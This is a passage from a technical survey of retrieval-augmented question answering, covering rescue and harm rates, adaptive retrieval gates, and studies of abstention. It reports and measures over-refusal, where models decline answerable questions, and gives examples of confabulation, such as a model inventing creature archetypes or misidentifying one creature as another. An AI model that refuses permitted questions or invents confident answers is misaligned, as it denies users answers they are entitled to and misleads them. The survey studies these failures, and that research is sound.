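Dong and colleagues measured the two rates in seven settings with about 2,000 questions each. The questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, two sets of search-engine queries. Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B answered each question from memory and then with different numbers of passages, up to five. In three settings, the retriever chose from a small pool of passages prepared for each question, which usually contained the answer. In the other four, it searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.

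| Questions | Model | Source of passages | From memory | With five passages | Rescue rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | pool | 0.541 | 0.841 | 0.337 | 0.037 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | pool | 0.237 | 0.659 | 0.443 | 0.021 |
| MS MARCO | Qwen3-8B | pool | 0.147 | 0.308 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 0.541 | 0.555 | 0.147 | 0.132 |
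| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.169 | 0.084 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia | 0.682 | 0.616 | 0.092 | 0.158 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-32B | Wikipedia | 0.348 | 0.346 | 0.123 | 0.125 |

Accuracy with retrieval equals accuracy from memory plus the rescue rate minus the harm rate. On TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages, Qwen3-8B has an accuracy of 0.541 from memory, a rescue rate of 0.147 and a harm rate of 0.132, so its accuracy with retrieval is 0.555 after rounding. Retrieval changes whether the answer is correct on more than a quarter of the questions, for a net gain of 1.4 percentage points. With the pools, the same model reaches 0.841 on the same questions, because retrieval corrects more than twice as many wrong answers and spoils far fewer correct ones.

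Qwen3-32B can recall more trivia than Qwen3-8B, but always retrieving from Wikipedia lowers its accuracy from 0.682 to 0.616. Dong and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains a reference answer. This favours long answers, and Qwen3-32B writes longer ones when given passages, so the scoring method can't explain the drop. On a stricter measure, based on words shared with the reference answer, its score falls by more, from 0.589 to 0.477.

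The effect also appears with another model and with keyword search. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 TriviaQA questions. The model scored 0.636 without retrieval and 0.610 when it used BM25 to retrieve for every question.

### When retrieval pays

The two rates lead directly to a condition for when blanket retrieval is worthwhile. Let $\rho^+$ be the rescue rate and $\rho^-$ the harm rate. If retrieval costs $c$ per question and a right answer is worth $v$ more than a wrong one, then retrieving every time beats never retrieving when

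$$v\,(\rho^+-\rho^-)>c$$

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the rescue rate exceeds the harm rate by about 0.014 with Wikipedia passages and 0.300 with the pools. It therefore takes around 70 retrievals to gain one correct answer from Wikipedia and between three and four from the pools. If each retrieval cost one cent, a correct answer would have to be worth at least 70 cents to justify retrieving from Wikipedia and about 3 cents to justify using the pools. In medicine or law, the value of a correct answer, $v$, may be so large that almost any cost is acceptable. But if the harm rate exceeds the rescue rate, as it does for Qwen3-32B, retrieving for every question isn't worthwhile, however large $v$ is.

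It helps to separate how much the model knows from how good the retrieval is. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy from memory, $r$ the chance that retrieval fixes an answer that would have been wrong, and $h$ the chance that it spoils one that would have been right. Then $\rho^+=(1-p)\,r$ and $\rho^-=p\,h$, and the condition becomes

$$p<\frac{r-c/v}{r+h}$$

Even if retrieval is free, there is a level of knowledge above which it does more harm than good. The TriviaQA results give these values:

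| Model and source | $p$ | $r$ | $h$ | Retrieval helps if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B, pool | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

The two models hardly differ in how often a Wikipedia passage corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. If anything, the larger model keeps a slightly higher share of its correct answers. Retrieval hurts the larger model mainly because it has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. As models learn more, a retriever has to improve to remain useful on the same questions.

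Good evidence raises the limit to 0.91, but models still exceed it on some questions, such as Pathirage and Srijomkwan's familiar ones, which they nearly always answered correctly from memory. The values of $r$ and $h$ would be different for these questions, and models are probably less likely to abandon correct answers that they recall so reliably. But with so few errors left to fix, retrieval can hardly improve accuracy enough to be worth using.

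Grounded answers come with text that readers can check, a benefit of blanket retrieval that this calculation leaves out. Some organisations will pay for that even if accuracy stays the same.

### Retrieving only when the model needs it

Adaptive retrieval is the usual response to these costs. Suppose that a perfect gate knew in advance which questions retrieval would rescue and which it would harm. The system would then be right whenever the model could be right either way. Its accuracy would equal accuracy from memory plus the rescue rate, and also accuracy with retrieval plus the harm rate. Dong and colleagues conclude that the perfect gate beats the better of the two fixed policies, always retrieving and never retrieving, by exactly

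$$\min(\rho^+,\rho^-)$$

On TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages, that is 13.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 9.2 for Qwen3-32B. With the pools, it is 3.7 points. When retrieval rarely does harm, retrieving for every question is already close to the best possible policy for accuracy, so a gate can save money but can't improve the answers much.

Early methods for deciding when to retrieve relied on popularity. Mallen and colleagues (2023) proposed retrieving only when the person or thing in the question was little known, since models are most accurate about famous ones. This decision takes little compute because the model doesn't have to run first. But it needs a measure of fame, which a company's internal documents don't provide, and a question about a famous person can still require an obscure fact.

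Later gates mostly use the model's own uncertainty. The system has the model draft an answer from memory and computes a confidence score from the probabilities of the words in it. Dong and colleagues use the average log-probability of the draft's $T$ tokens:

$$s(q)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If the score is above a threshold, the draft becomes the answer. Otherwise the system retrieves and the model answers again.

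Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 adaptive methods on six sets of 500 questions. Twenty-seven were simple uncertainty scores like this one, and eight were more elaborate published systems. AdaptiveRAG trains a classifier to send each question to no retrieval, one retrieval or repeated retrieval. DRAGIN tracks word probabilities as the model writes and searches when an important word is uncertain. Rowen checks whether the answers agree across English and Chinese and across models, and retrieves if they don't. The table gives the share of answers that contained the reference answer on three of the sets. Questions in the last set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, each require several facts.

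| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.446 | 0.636 | 0.318 | 1 |
| Always retrieve once | 0.496 | 0.610 | 0.374 | 1 |
| Best uncertainty score | 0.512 | 0.662 | 0.384 | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 0.496 | 0.628 | 0.454 | 1.5 to 5.2 |
| DRAGIN | 0.480 | 0.666 | 0.456 | 4.1 to 5.8 |
| Rowen (hybrid version) | 0.494 | 0.656 | 0.444 | 53 to 62 |

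On TriviaQA, the best uncertainty score beat both fixed policies while retrieving for 28% of the questions. Rowen did slightly worse with about 40 times as many model calls. The comparison slightly favors the simple scores, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues picked the best one for each dataset after seeing the results. They also describe the simple scores as comparable to the elaborate systems on questions that need several facts, but on 2WikiMultiHopQA the simple scores trail by about seven points. A method that retrieves at most once can't collect facts that take several searches to find.

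### Why the gate can use up the saving

Studies of adaptive retrieval usually compare it with retrieving many passages for every question. Dong and colleagues object that a system could also save money by reading fewer passages every time, or by retrieving for a random half of the questions. So they gave each gate and these simple policies the same limit on the average number of passages, and set all thresholds on questions excluded from the final scores.

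With a limit of half a passage per question, some questions had to go without one. Gates that withheld passages from the questions on which the model was most confident did better than random selection in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. With a limit of one passage or more, the gates produced large gains only with Wikipedia. The largest was 5.1 points, for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where the gate skipped retrieval on 61% of the questions. With the pools, giving every question two or three passages worked at least as well as the gate.

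Confidence was also a poor guide to how much to read. Dong and colleagues took the questions whose outcome a passage changed and measured how well low confidence separated the rescues from the harms, where 0.5 is again chance. Scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for adding the first passage, but only from 0.44 to 0.58 for going from one passage to five. A model's confidence in its draft therefore has some value in predicting whether it needs help, but almost none in predicting whether the first passage will be enough.

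These comparisons count passages and ignore the cost of the draft, which the model has to write for every question, including the ones that then go to retrieval. If the draft takes time $P$, retrieving and answering takes time $R$, and the gate skips retrieval on a share $\sigma$ of the questions, then the gate is faster than always retrieving only if

$$P+(1-\sigma)R<R,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \sigma>\frac{P}{R}$$

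For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the draft takes 107 milliseconds, and retrieving and answering with one Wikipedia passage takes 132. The gate has to skip retrieval for 81% of the questions before it saves any time. With five passages, retrieving and answering takes 201 milliseconds, and the threshold falls to 53%. With the pools and a limit of two passages, the gates skipped retrieval for at most 19% of the questions, so they made the system slower.

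When Dong and colleagues allowed the simple policies as much time as the gates, the gates did better in only three of the seven settings, all of them with Wikipedia passages. At a limit of two passages, their leads were 4.4, 3.2 and 1.0 points. The 3.2-point lead, for Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions, is doubtful because in the comparison at equal numbers of passages, the same gate's lead fell from 3.5 points to 0.6 when answers had to match the reference exactly.

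Moskvoretskii and colleagues found the same problem. On an earlier version of SQuAD, the system using their best uncertainty score retrieved for 96% of the questions. It made almost two model calls per question and had an accuracy of 0.318, against 0.312 for always retrieving with one call. Their call counts also seem to leave out the multiple sample answers that some of the scores require.

A gate could use less computation by judging confidence from the first few words of the draft, as some published methods do. An assistant that decides whether to search can skip the draft. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast made this decision almost perfectly on Pathirage and Srijomkwan's familiar questions, but the models Xie and colleagues tested searched about 70% more than they needed to.

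A builder can test whether a gate is worthwhile on a sample of real questions. Dong and colleagues simulated this with samples of 400, using a rule that selects the fastest policy within one percentage point of the most accurate fixed one. When one policy was clearly best, the rule nearly always selected it. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia passages, where several policies were close, the simplest version of the rule selected a policy that broke the one-point limit in 56% of trials. A more cautious version reduced this to 10%.

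### Making models harder to mislead

Another approach is to retrieve for every question but reduce the harm. Yoran and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with Llama-2-13B. In the first, the model answered once with the retrieved passage and once from memory. A small second model then judged whether the passage supported the answer given with it, and if it didn't, the system used the answer from memory. This stopped retrieval from lowering accuracy, but it also lost much of the benefit on questions where retrieval helped. In a sample of useful answers that the check had rejected, the passage did support about half.

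Their second method was to train the model on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, each paired with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, in equal proportions. They trained it to give the right answer whichever kind of passage it received. Given the top search result, the trained model scored 45.7 on Natural Questions, while the best version of Llama-2-70B, which is five times as large and didn't have this training, scored 42.4. Given random passages, it did about as well as a model trained and tested without retrieval.

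Training on the mixture helped mostly in cases that real retrievers rarely produce. Across three sets of questions, the model scored 3.2 points higher than one trained only on top results when given random passages, but only 0.4 points higher when given low-ranked ones. The useless passages that retrievers return tend to be on topic, like the one about Jason Gerhardt. Training also doesn't reduce the fees or the waiting time.

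### What may change with larger models

The open-weight models in the experiments on spoiled answers, gates and training have at most 70 billion weights, which is small compared with current frontier models. Dong and colleagues also turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode and limited answers to 24 tokens. The formulas apply to models of any size, but the rates will differ. Frontier models answer more questions correctly from memory, which leaves retrieval fewer errors to fix. They may also be better at detecting when a passage doesn't answer the question, which would lower the harm rate. If a model reasons at length before it answers, drafting a full answer from memory to decide whether to search takes a lot of compute.

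There is little direct evidence on how these effects balance. In tests by Ceron and colleagues, search gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 no clear gain. Retrieval may have changed very few of their answers, or it may have corrected many and made about as many others wrong. The average scores don't distinguish between these two cases, but in the second, a good gate could improve accuracy considerably.

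## Whether retrieval makes a model more or less willing to say it does not know

The third premise is that a model will acknowledge when the evidence for an answer is missing and decline to answer. Four studies bear on whether retrieval makes this more likely, and their results seem to conflict. Two found that models abstained less with retrieval, and one found that they abstained more than three times as often. In the fourth, useless passages made a model decline questions it could have answered from memory. Much of the conflict probably comes from differences in the questions, instructions and scoring.

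### Responses to a missing fact

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on the video game *Minecraft*, which its developer regularly adds to. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor gives a horse. The answer is 4, but the game's wiki had no page on copper horse armor until July 2025. The retriever, which could search only a March 2025 copy of the wiki, returned passages that list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

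Asked how many points copper horse armor gives, Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages lacked the answer and that answering would require knowing whether the item exists. This is abstention, which means withholding an answer and acknowledging that the knowledge is missing. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points, then offered the figure for golden armor. This is premise denial, which means asserting without support that the thing asked about does not exist. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, answered 8 points. Thakur and colleagues call this confabulation, which means filling a gap in knowledge with plausible but invented details.

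Qwen3 had no grounds for denying that the armor existed, though such a denial can look like caution. An item missing from documents dated March 2025 may exist by the time somebody asks about it. A player who is holding the armor will notice the mistake, but a program that uses the answer as one step in a longer task may not.

Models also make the opposite mistake, over-refusal, which means declining a question they could have answered correctly. Thakur and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, which creature scares off cave spiders. The top passage stated that cave spiders are afraid of armadillos, but the model replied that the context did not contain the answer.

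A model that declines everything never confabulates, so a fair test needs two rates. Let $U$ be the questions that neither the model nor the store can answer, and $K$ the questions that the model could answer correctly. Then

$$\text{correct abstention rate}=\frac{\text{abstentions on }U}{|U|},\qquad \text{over-refusal rate}=\frac{\text{refusals on }K}{|K|}$$

A drop in the overall number of abstentions could reflect a change in either rate, and the two have opposite implications.

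### When the questions have answers

The view that retrieval discourages abstention comes largely from Joren and colleagues, who introduced the idea of sufficient context. In their tests, retrieval lowered the share of questions on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. They suggest that having any context at all may make a model more confident.

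All the questions had answers, so retrieval was supposed to reduce abstention. The figures probably come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, because that is the set on which Gemini abstained from every question without retrieval. A model that abstained only when the context was insufficient would have done so on about 23% of FreshQA's questions. Gemini abstained slightly less often than that, GPT-4o somewhat more often and Claude more than twice as often. These totals therefore don't show that retrieval made the models answer when they should have abstained.

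It is more informative to look at what replaced the lost abstentions. Joren and colleagues report this for two small open-weight models on two sets of questions that often require several facts:

| Model and questions | Correct, without → with retrieval | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 2.8% → 19.6% | 76.4% → 53.6% | 20.8% → 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 18.8% → 36.8% | 57.0% → 40.4% | 24.2% → 22.8% |
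| Mistral 7B, MuSiQue | 6.6% → 28.8% | 29.8% → 11.8% | 63.6% → 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 32.0% → 46.6% | 7.6% → 9.2% | 60.4% → 44.2% |

Wrong answers became more common in only one of the four cases, where they rose by 6 percentage points while correct answers rose by 16.8.

Rashtchian and Juan, two of the study's co-authors, report in their blog post that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and to 66.1% with insufficient context. They don't name the set of questions. They also appear to compare all the questions, answered from memory, with only those for which retrieval failed, which are likely to be harder. If so, part of the rise comes from the change of questions. The paper reports a lower error rate for Gemma 2 27B, the version it tested. On the 52 cases that people had labelled insufficient, this model answered wrongly 34.6% of the time and abstained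 55.8% of the time.

The cases labelled by people also show that models can often detect when evidence is missing. The five models tested abstained on 50 to 73% of the insufficient cases and on only 2 to 11% of the sufficient ones. But they gave wrong answers to 15 to 40% of the insufficient cases, which is too many for abstention to be a reliable safeguard.

### Declining what the model knows

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model declines questions it should answer. They sampled 16 answers to each question from the model's memory and, if it was usually right, counted the question as one it should answer. They then gave the model ten passages, either all irrelevant or with one that contained the answer. The irrelevant passages resembled the question in wording and meaning, as a real retriever's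 mistakes would.

The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on questions in Chinese. The shares of correct and wrong answers are calculated from the precision and refusal rates that Zhou and colleagues report.

| Passages | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 57% | 3% | 0% |
| Ten irrelevant | 11% | 53% | 36% | 36% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

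When given ten irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer far more often, but it was hardly any better at distinguishing the questions it should decline. It refused about 36% of the questions it should have answered and, by the same arithmetic, about 37% of the rest. Most of the new refusals replaced correct answers, and the share of wrong answers barely changed.

Zhou and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, because a system could use confidence to decide when to abstain. They used the Brier score:

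$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the model's confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a model that always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. One measure of confidence was the share of the 16 sampled answers that agreed with the most common one. Refusals did not count towards the score.

| Model | No passages | Ten irrelevant | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
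|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Chinese questions | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Llama, English questions | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |

By this measure, confidence is a good guide when the passages contain the answer but a poor one when they don't, which is when the decision to abstain matters most. But the result depends on the measure. When Llama stated its confidence as a number, irrelevant passages improved its score from 0.445 to 0.139 (lower is better) with one version of the prompt.

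### When the fact is missing from every source

The studies by Joren and by Zhou used questions with known answers. The third premise concerns questions whose answers are in neither the store nor the model, and Thakur and colleagues built DeclineCraft to test those. Their store was the *Minecraft* wiki as of 31 March 2025, with 2,642 pages. They wrote 700 questions that these pages answer and 300 whose answers appear only on pages created later.

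Each question begins with a short scenario about a familiar part of the game, such as riding a horse across the plains. These scenarios make the test harder because the retriever tends to return passages about them. Without the scenarios, the average correct abstention rate of ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models. They ran 13 of them both with and without reasoning, which made 40 configurations. Each answered from memory, then with five passages from a single retrieval, then with iterative retrieval, in which the model could ask for up to two further rounds. The averages were:

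| | From memory | One retrieval | Iterative retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gave an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy score | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single retrieval raised the correct abstention rate by a statistically significant margin in 38 of the 40 configurations. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so the gain did not come from declining more questions of every kind. This is a much better result than Qwen-2.5-7B's near-random refusals. When a passage with the answer exists, DeclineCraft's retriever finds it 91% of the time, so models can use the retrieved passages to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The ten irrelevant passages that Zhou and colleagues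 used did not differ in this way between known and unknown questions.

Even so, the average configuration failed to acknowledge the gap on 44% of the unanswerable questions after one retrieval. The premise is therefore false in general, although some models come closer to meeting it. Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning off, abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones.

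A model might have answered some of the later questions correctly because its training included the newer pages. Thakur and colleagues checked for this by scoring the answers that models gave from memory. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8%, although its knowledge ends in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. It must have guessed from older rules of the game, for instance that new copper tools work like iron ones. No other model scored higher, so there is no sign that any of them had learned the new pages.

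### When the question itself is at fault

Xie and colleagues, who proposed the measure of tokens per correct response, found that search made abstention slightly worse. Half of their questions were unanswerable because they asked about something nobody knows, assumed something false, or left out information needed to settle what they meant. Each of these had a similar but answerable partner. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the US state, and its partner specifies the country.

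Across nine models, search lowered the abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7%, even as it raised accuracy on answerable ones. That is a drop of 7.0 percentage points, or 12.8% in relative terms, which is the figure the paper reports.

Most of the fall in abstention comes from one model. Hermes3-3B, which has only 3 billion weights, dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Recalculating the averages without it gives a different picture:

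| Unanswerable question | Example | Abstention, all nine models | Without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 65.0% → 60.4% | 63.1% → 63.5% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% → 60.7% | 67.8% → 64.1% |
| Underspecified | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% → 22.0% | 27.1% → 23.2% |
| All | | 54.7% → 47.7% | 52.7% → 50.2% |

For the other eight models, the overall fall is about 2.5 points, and it occurs only on questions with a false premise or an ambiguity. There is no fall on questions whose answers nobody knows, which are the closest of the three types to DeclineCraft's missing facts.

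### Why the results differ

| Study | Questions behind the abstention figures | Retrieval | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | all have answers | fixed passages | fewer abstentions, mostly replaced by correct answers in the small models |
| Zhou and colleagues | all have answers | ten chosen passages | many more refusals if all are irrelevant, none if one is relevant |
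| Thakur and colleagues | answer is newer than the store and the models | one round, or up to three | large rise, partly lost with further rounds |
| Xie and colleagues | no proper answer exists | up to ten searches, as the model chooses | small fall, large in one small model |

One explanation fits most of these results, though none of the studies tested it directly. Models may abstain when the passages visibly lack an answer and respond when the passages contain something that could serve as one. A search for the capital of Georgia returns a passage that names Tbilisi or Atlanta, and either name gives the model an answer and makes the ambiguity easier to miss. A search for copper horse armor returns a list of four other materials, which makes it easier for the model to notice that copper is missing than if it relied on memory.

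The best support comes from Xie and colleagues, who had a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions. Positive documents seemed to support an answer, which for these questions means that they were misleading. Negative documents indicated that the question had no answer, for instance by describing the matter as uncertain or contradicting the question's assumption. Abstention rates across six models varied enormously with the mixture:

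| Documents retrieved | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Only positive | 16 to 20% |
| At least as many positive as negative | 36 to 57% |
| More negative than positive | 72 to 84% |
| Only negative | 89 to 99% |

(It is unclear how many questions fell into each group. The paper labels a column as giving these shares, but its figures add up to 200%, so they are more likely to be the share of negative documents.)

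Only 13 to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions were negative. People write far more about known facts than about unknowns, so a search for an unknowable fact mostly returns related facts. The differences in the table may exaggerate the effect of the documents, since questions for which negative documents are retrieved may also be easier to recognise as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial negative documents per question to the store, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suggest that the retriever may have ranked these documents too low, or that the positive ones outnumbered them.

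Scoring explains some of the gap between the studies. Thakur and colleagues count a premise denial as a failure because the model cannot know that the item doesn't exist. But the premise of the tiger question is false, so a model that points this out has responded correctly. If premise denials counted as abstentions in DeclineCraft, the abstention rates would be 49.5% from memory, 70.2% with one retrieval and 63.9% with iterative retrieval. The gain from retrieval would shrink from 39 points to 21.

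Whether premise denials count as abstentions matters even more when comparing models. With one retrieval, Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 family on 35.1%. Counting premise denials raises these rates to 72.0% and 73.9%, so the models would appear about equally cautious on a benchmark that treats every kind of refusal alike.

DeclineCraft also uses different instructions with and without retrieval. Both prompts tell the model to refuse if it lacks the answer, but they supply different wording for the refusal. With retrieval, the model is told to say that the provided context doesn't contain the answer, and without it, that it doesn't know. The model only has to check the text in the prompt to give the first reply, but it has to judge what it remembers to give the second. This difference may account for some of the rise from 17.1% to 56.4%, but the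 experiment can't separate its effect from that of the passages.

Instructions can have effects this large. Thakur and colleagues also tested a prompt, taken from another benchmark, that tells models to answer only from the context, and they supplied one passage per question. Models then declined 93 to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33 to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5 to 19% under DeclineCraft's own prompt. In Xie and colleagues' tests, explicitly telling six models with search that they could abstain raised their average abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2%, a larger change than search itself caused.

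A model's abstention rate without retrieval also limits how far retrieval can change it. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieval in Joren and colleagues' test, so retrieval could not raise its rate. DeclineCraft's models averaged 17.1% without retrieval, so their rates could rise substantially. The starting rate can't fully explain the changes, however. Qwen3 30B-A3B without reasoning fell from 49.0% to 44.7%, the only decline among the 40 configurations, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started higher and rose from 56.7% to 77.7%.

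### More rounds of searching

In DeclineCraft's iterative retrieval, the model reads the first five passages and judges whether they are enough. If they aren't, it writes up to five follow-up questions and the system adds up to five more passages. This can happen twice, so the final prompt can contain up to 15 passages. Correct abstention was significantly lower than with a single retrieval in 30 of the 40 configurations and significantly higher in none, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than a point.

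One of the unanswerable questions asked for the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the developer added after March 2025. It has twelve, and which one a cube has depends on the block it has absorbed. GPT-OSS 120B gave a different response under each condition:

- From memory, it invented three archetypes, called Normal, Charged and Explosive.
- With one retrieval, it received passages that did not mention the creature, and it correctly abstained.
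- With iterative retrieval, it found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature. It then claimed that people sometimes call the Magma Cube a Sulfur Cube and listed that creature's three sizes.

The error in the last answer would be hard for a user to catch. The answer is based on a real page about a real creature, and the only invented part is the claim that this is the creature the user asked about.

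This example fits the idea that models answer when they find something that could pass for an answer, because each further search gives them another chance to find such material. But iterative retrieval also adds text, and extra text on its own seems to reduce abstention. For 11 models, the correct abstention rate was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten from a single retrieval and 44.9% with iterative retrieval. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) write in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that a longer context can hold more of the needed knowledge but also brings in irrelevant material that makes answers less accurate.

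A second test on eight models shows the trade-off. The figures for one passage are averages of the individual results that Thakur and colleagues report.

| Passages from a single retrieval | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 72.2% |

Increasing the number of retrieved passages from one to five lowers abstention by 6 points and raises accuracy by almost 16, a trade most builders would accept. Going from five to ten lowers abstention by another 2.5 points and raises accuracy by 1.8.

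More sophisticated retrieval also reduced correct abstention. Thakur and colleagues had one model rewrite each question into better search queries and another reorder the results by relevance. Average correct abstention over 12 models fell from 54.7% to 49.8%, while accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. Correct abstention fell in all 12 models, but few of the individual drops were statistically significant. Of the six retrieval methods tested, plain keyword search with BM25 had the highest abstention rate, at 59.4%, though models using it answered less well.

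Xie and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised the maximum number of search turns for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches, but the model kept abstaining less on unanswerable ones. Further rounds of searching therefore can't explain why the two studies got opposite results, since both found that more searching reduces abstention. In DeclineCraft, even the iterative system abstained far more often than the same models did when answering from memory.

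Developers nevertheless promote repeated searching as a way to make answers more reliable. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) presents a Google system that keeps searching for sufficient context before it answers. Repeated searching makes sense for business questions whose evidence is spread over several documents, and it did recover much of the accuracy that a single search lost in a large store. The risk arises when the store doesn't contain the evidence, which the system can't detect in advance.

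Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of up to nine turns that ended with the same test questions. As the conversation grew longer, the model abstained less often on the unanswerable final question if the earlier questions all had answers, while its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly if they were unanswerable. A staff chatbot that has just answered eight questions about leave correctly may therefore be more likely to invent an answer to an unanswerable ninth.

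### Reasoning, size and age of the model

Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models with extended reasoning turned on and off. Without retrieval, reasoning lowered the correct abstention rate by 14 points on average. The drop was statistically significant for eight models, and none improved significantly. With reasoning on, 372 abstentions became premise denials, while only 51 responses changed the other way. One possible reason is that a model that reasons first compares the unfamiliar item with everything it remembers about the game, finds no match and concludes that the item doesn't exist.

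If premise denials counted as abstentions, reasoning would raise abstention by 1.9 points on average. Reasoning therefore mostly changed how these models declined to answer, although some of the lost abstentions became invented answers.

With one retrieval, the average effect of reasoning on abstention was close to zero because opposite effects in different model families nearly cancelled out. Six Qwen3 models abstained 11.6 points more often with reasoning, and the other seven models abstained 11.6 points less often. Xie and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of o4-mini with search from low to high lowered abstention only slightly, from 46.6% to 45.4%. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, and the cost per correct response almost tripled.

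Larger models are more accurate, but they don't seem to be better at abstaining when they should. Among DeclineCraft's 20 open-weight models, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.60, where 1 means every larger model was more accurate than every smaller one. The correlation between size and correct abstention was −0.24, which is not statistically significant, though 20 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. Very small models may still have particular trouble, as Hermes3-3B did. Joren and colleagues also found that their smaller models often abstained or answered wrongly even when the context was sufficient.

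Across all 27 models, release date was also not significantly correlated with correct abstention (−0.16). When premise denials are counted as abstentions, the correlation rises to a significant 0.47. Newer families decline more of these questions, but often by answering that the thing asked about doesn't exist.

None of the four studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The closest they came were mid-sized commercial models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which abstained on 70.3% and 71.3% of DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions after one retrieval. Iterative retrieval lowered these rates to 52.7% and 66.7%. Newer models may do better, but the results so far give little reason to expect that scale alone will improve abstention.

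## Methods for making a retrieval system abstain, and what they give up

Retrieval alone doesn't make models abstain reliably, so builders can try to get them to abstain more often through instructions, a separate confidence check or further training. Most of these methods also make the system decline some questions it would have answered correctly, so a builder first has to decide how many correct answers to give up for each error avoided.

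### How sure a system should be before it answers

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $k$ points and abstaining earns nothing. If the system's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p-k(1-p)$$

Abstaining earns zero, so the system should answer only when

$$p\ge\frac{k}{k+1}$$

| Cost of a wrong answer, $k$ | Answer if confidence is at least | Average score from answering at 70% confidence |
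|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.5 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

If Alice's chatbot estimates a 70% chance that her company allows half days, it should answer when a mistake would only mean resubmitting a form, but abstain when she is about to buy a non-refundable flight.

Under the same scoring, a method for raising abstention is worth using when $k>a/b$, where $a$ is the share of all responses it changes from correct answers to abstentions and $b$ is the share it changes from wrong answers to abstentions. Raising the confidence threshold makes a system abstain more often, but how many correct answers it gives up for each wrong one it avoids depends on how well confidence separates the two. Improving that ratio requires better information about which answers are wrong.

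### Why grading without a penalty rewards guessing

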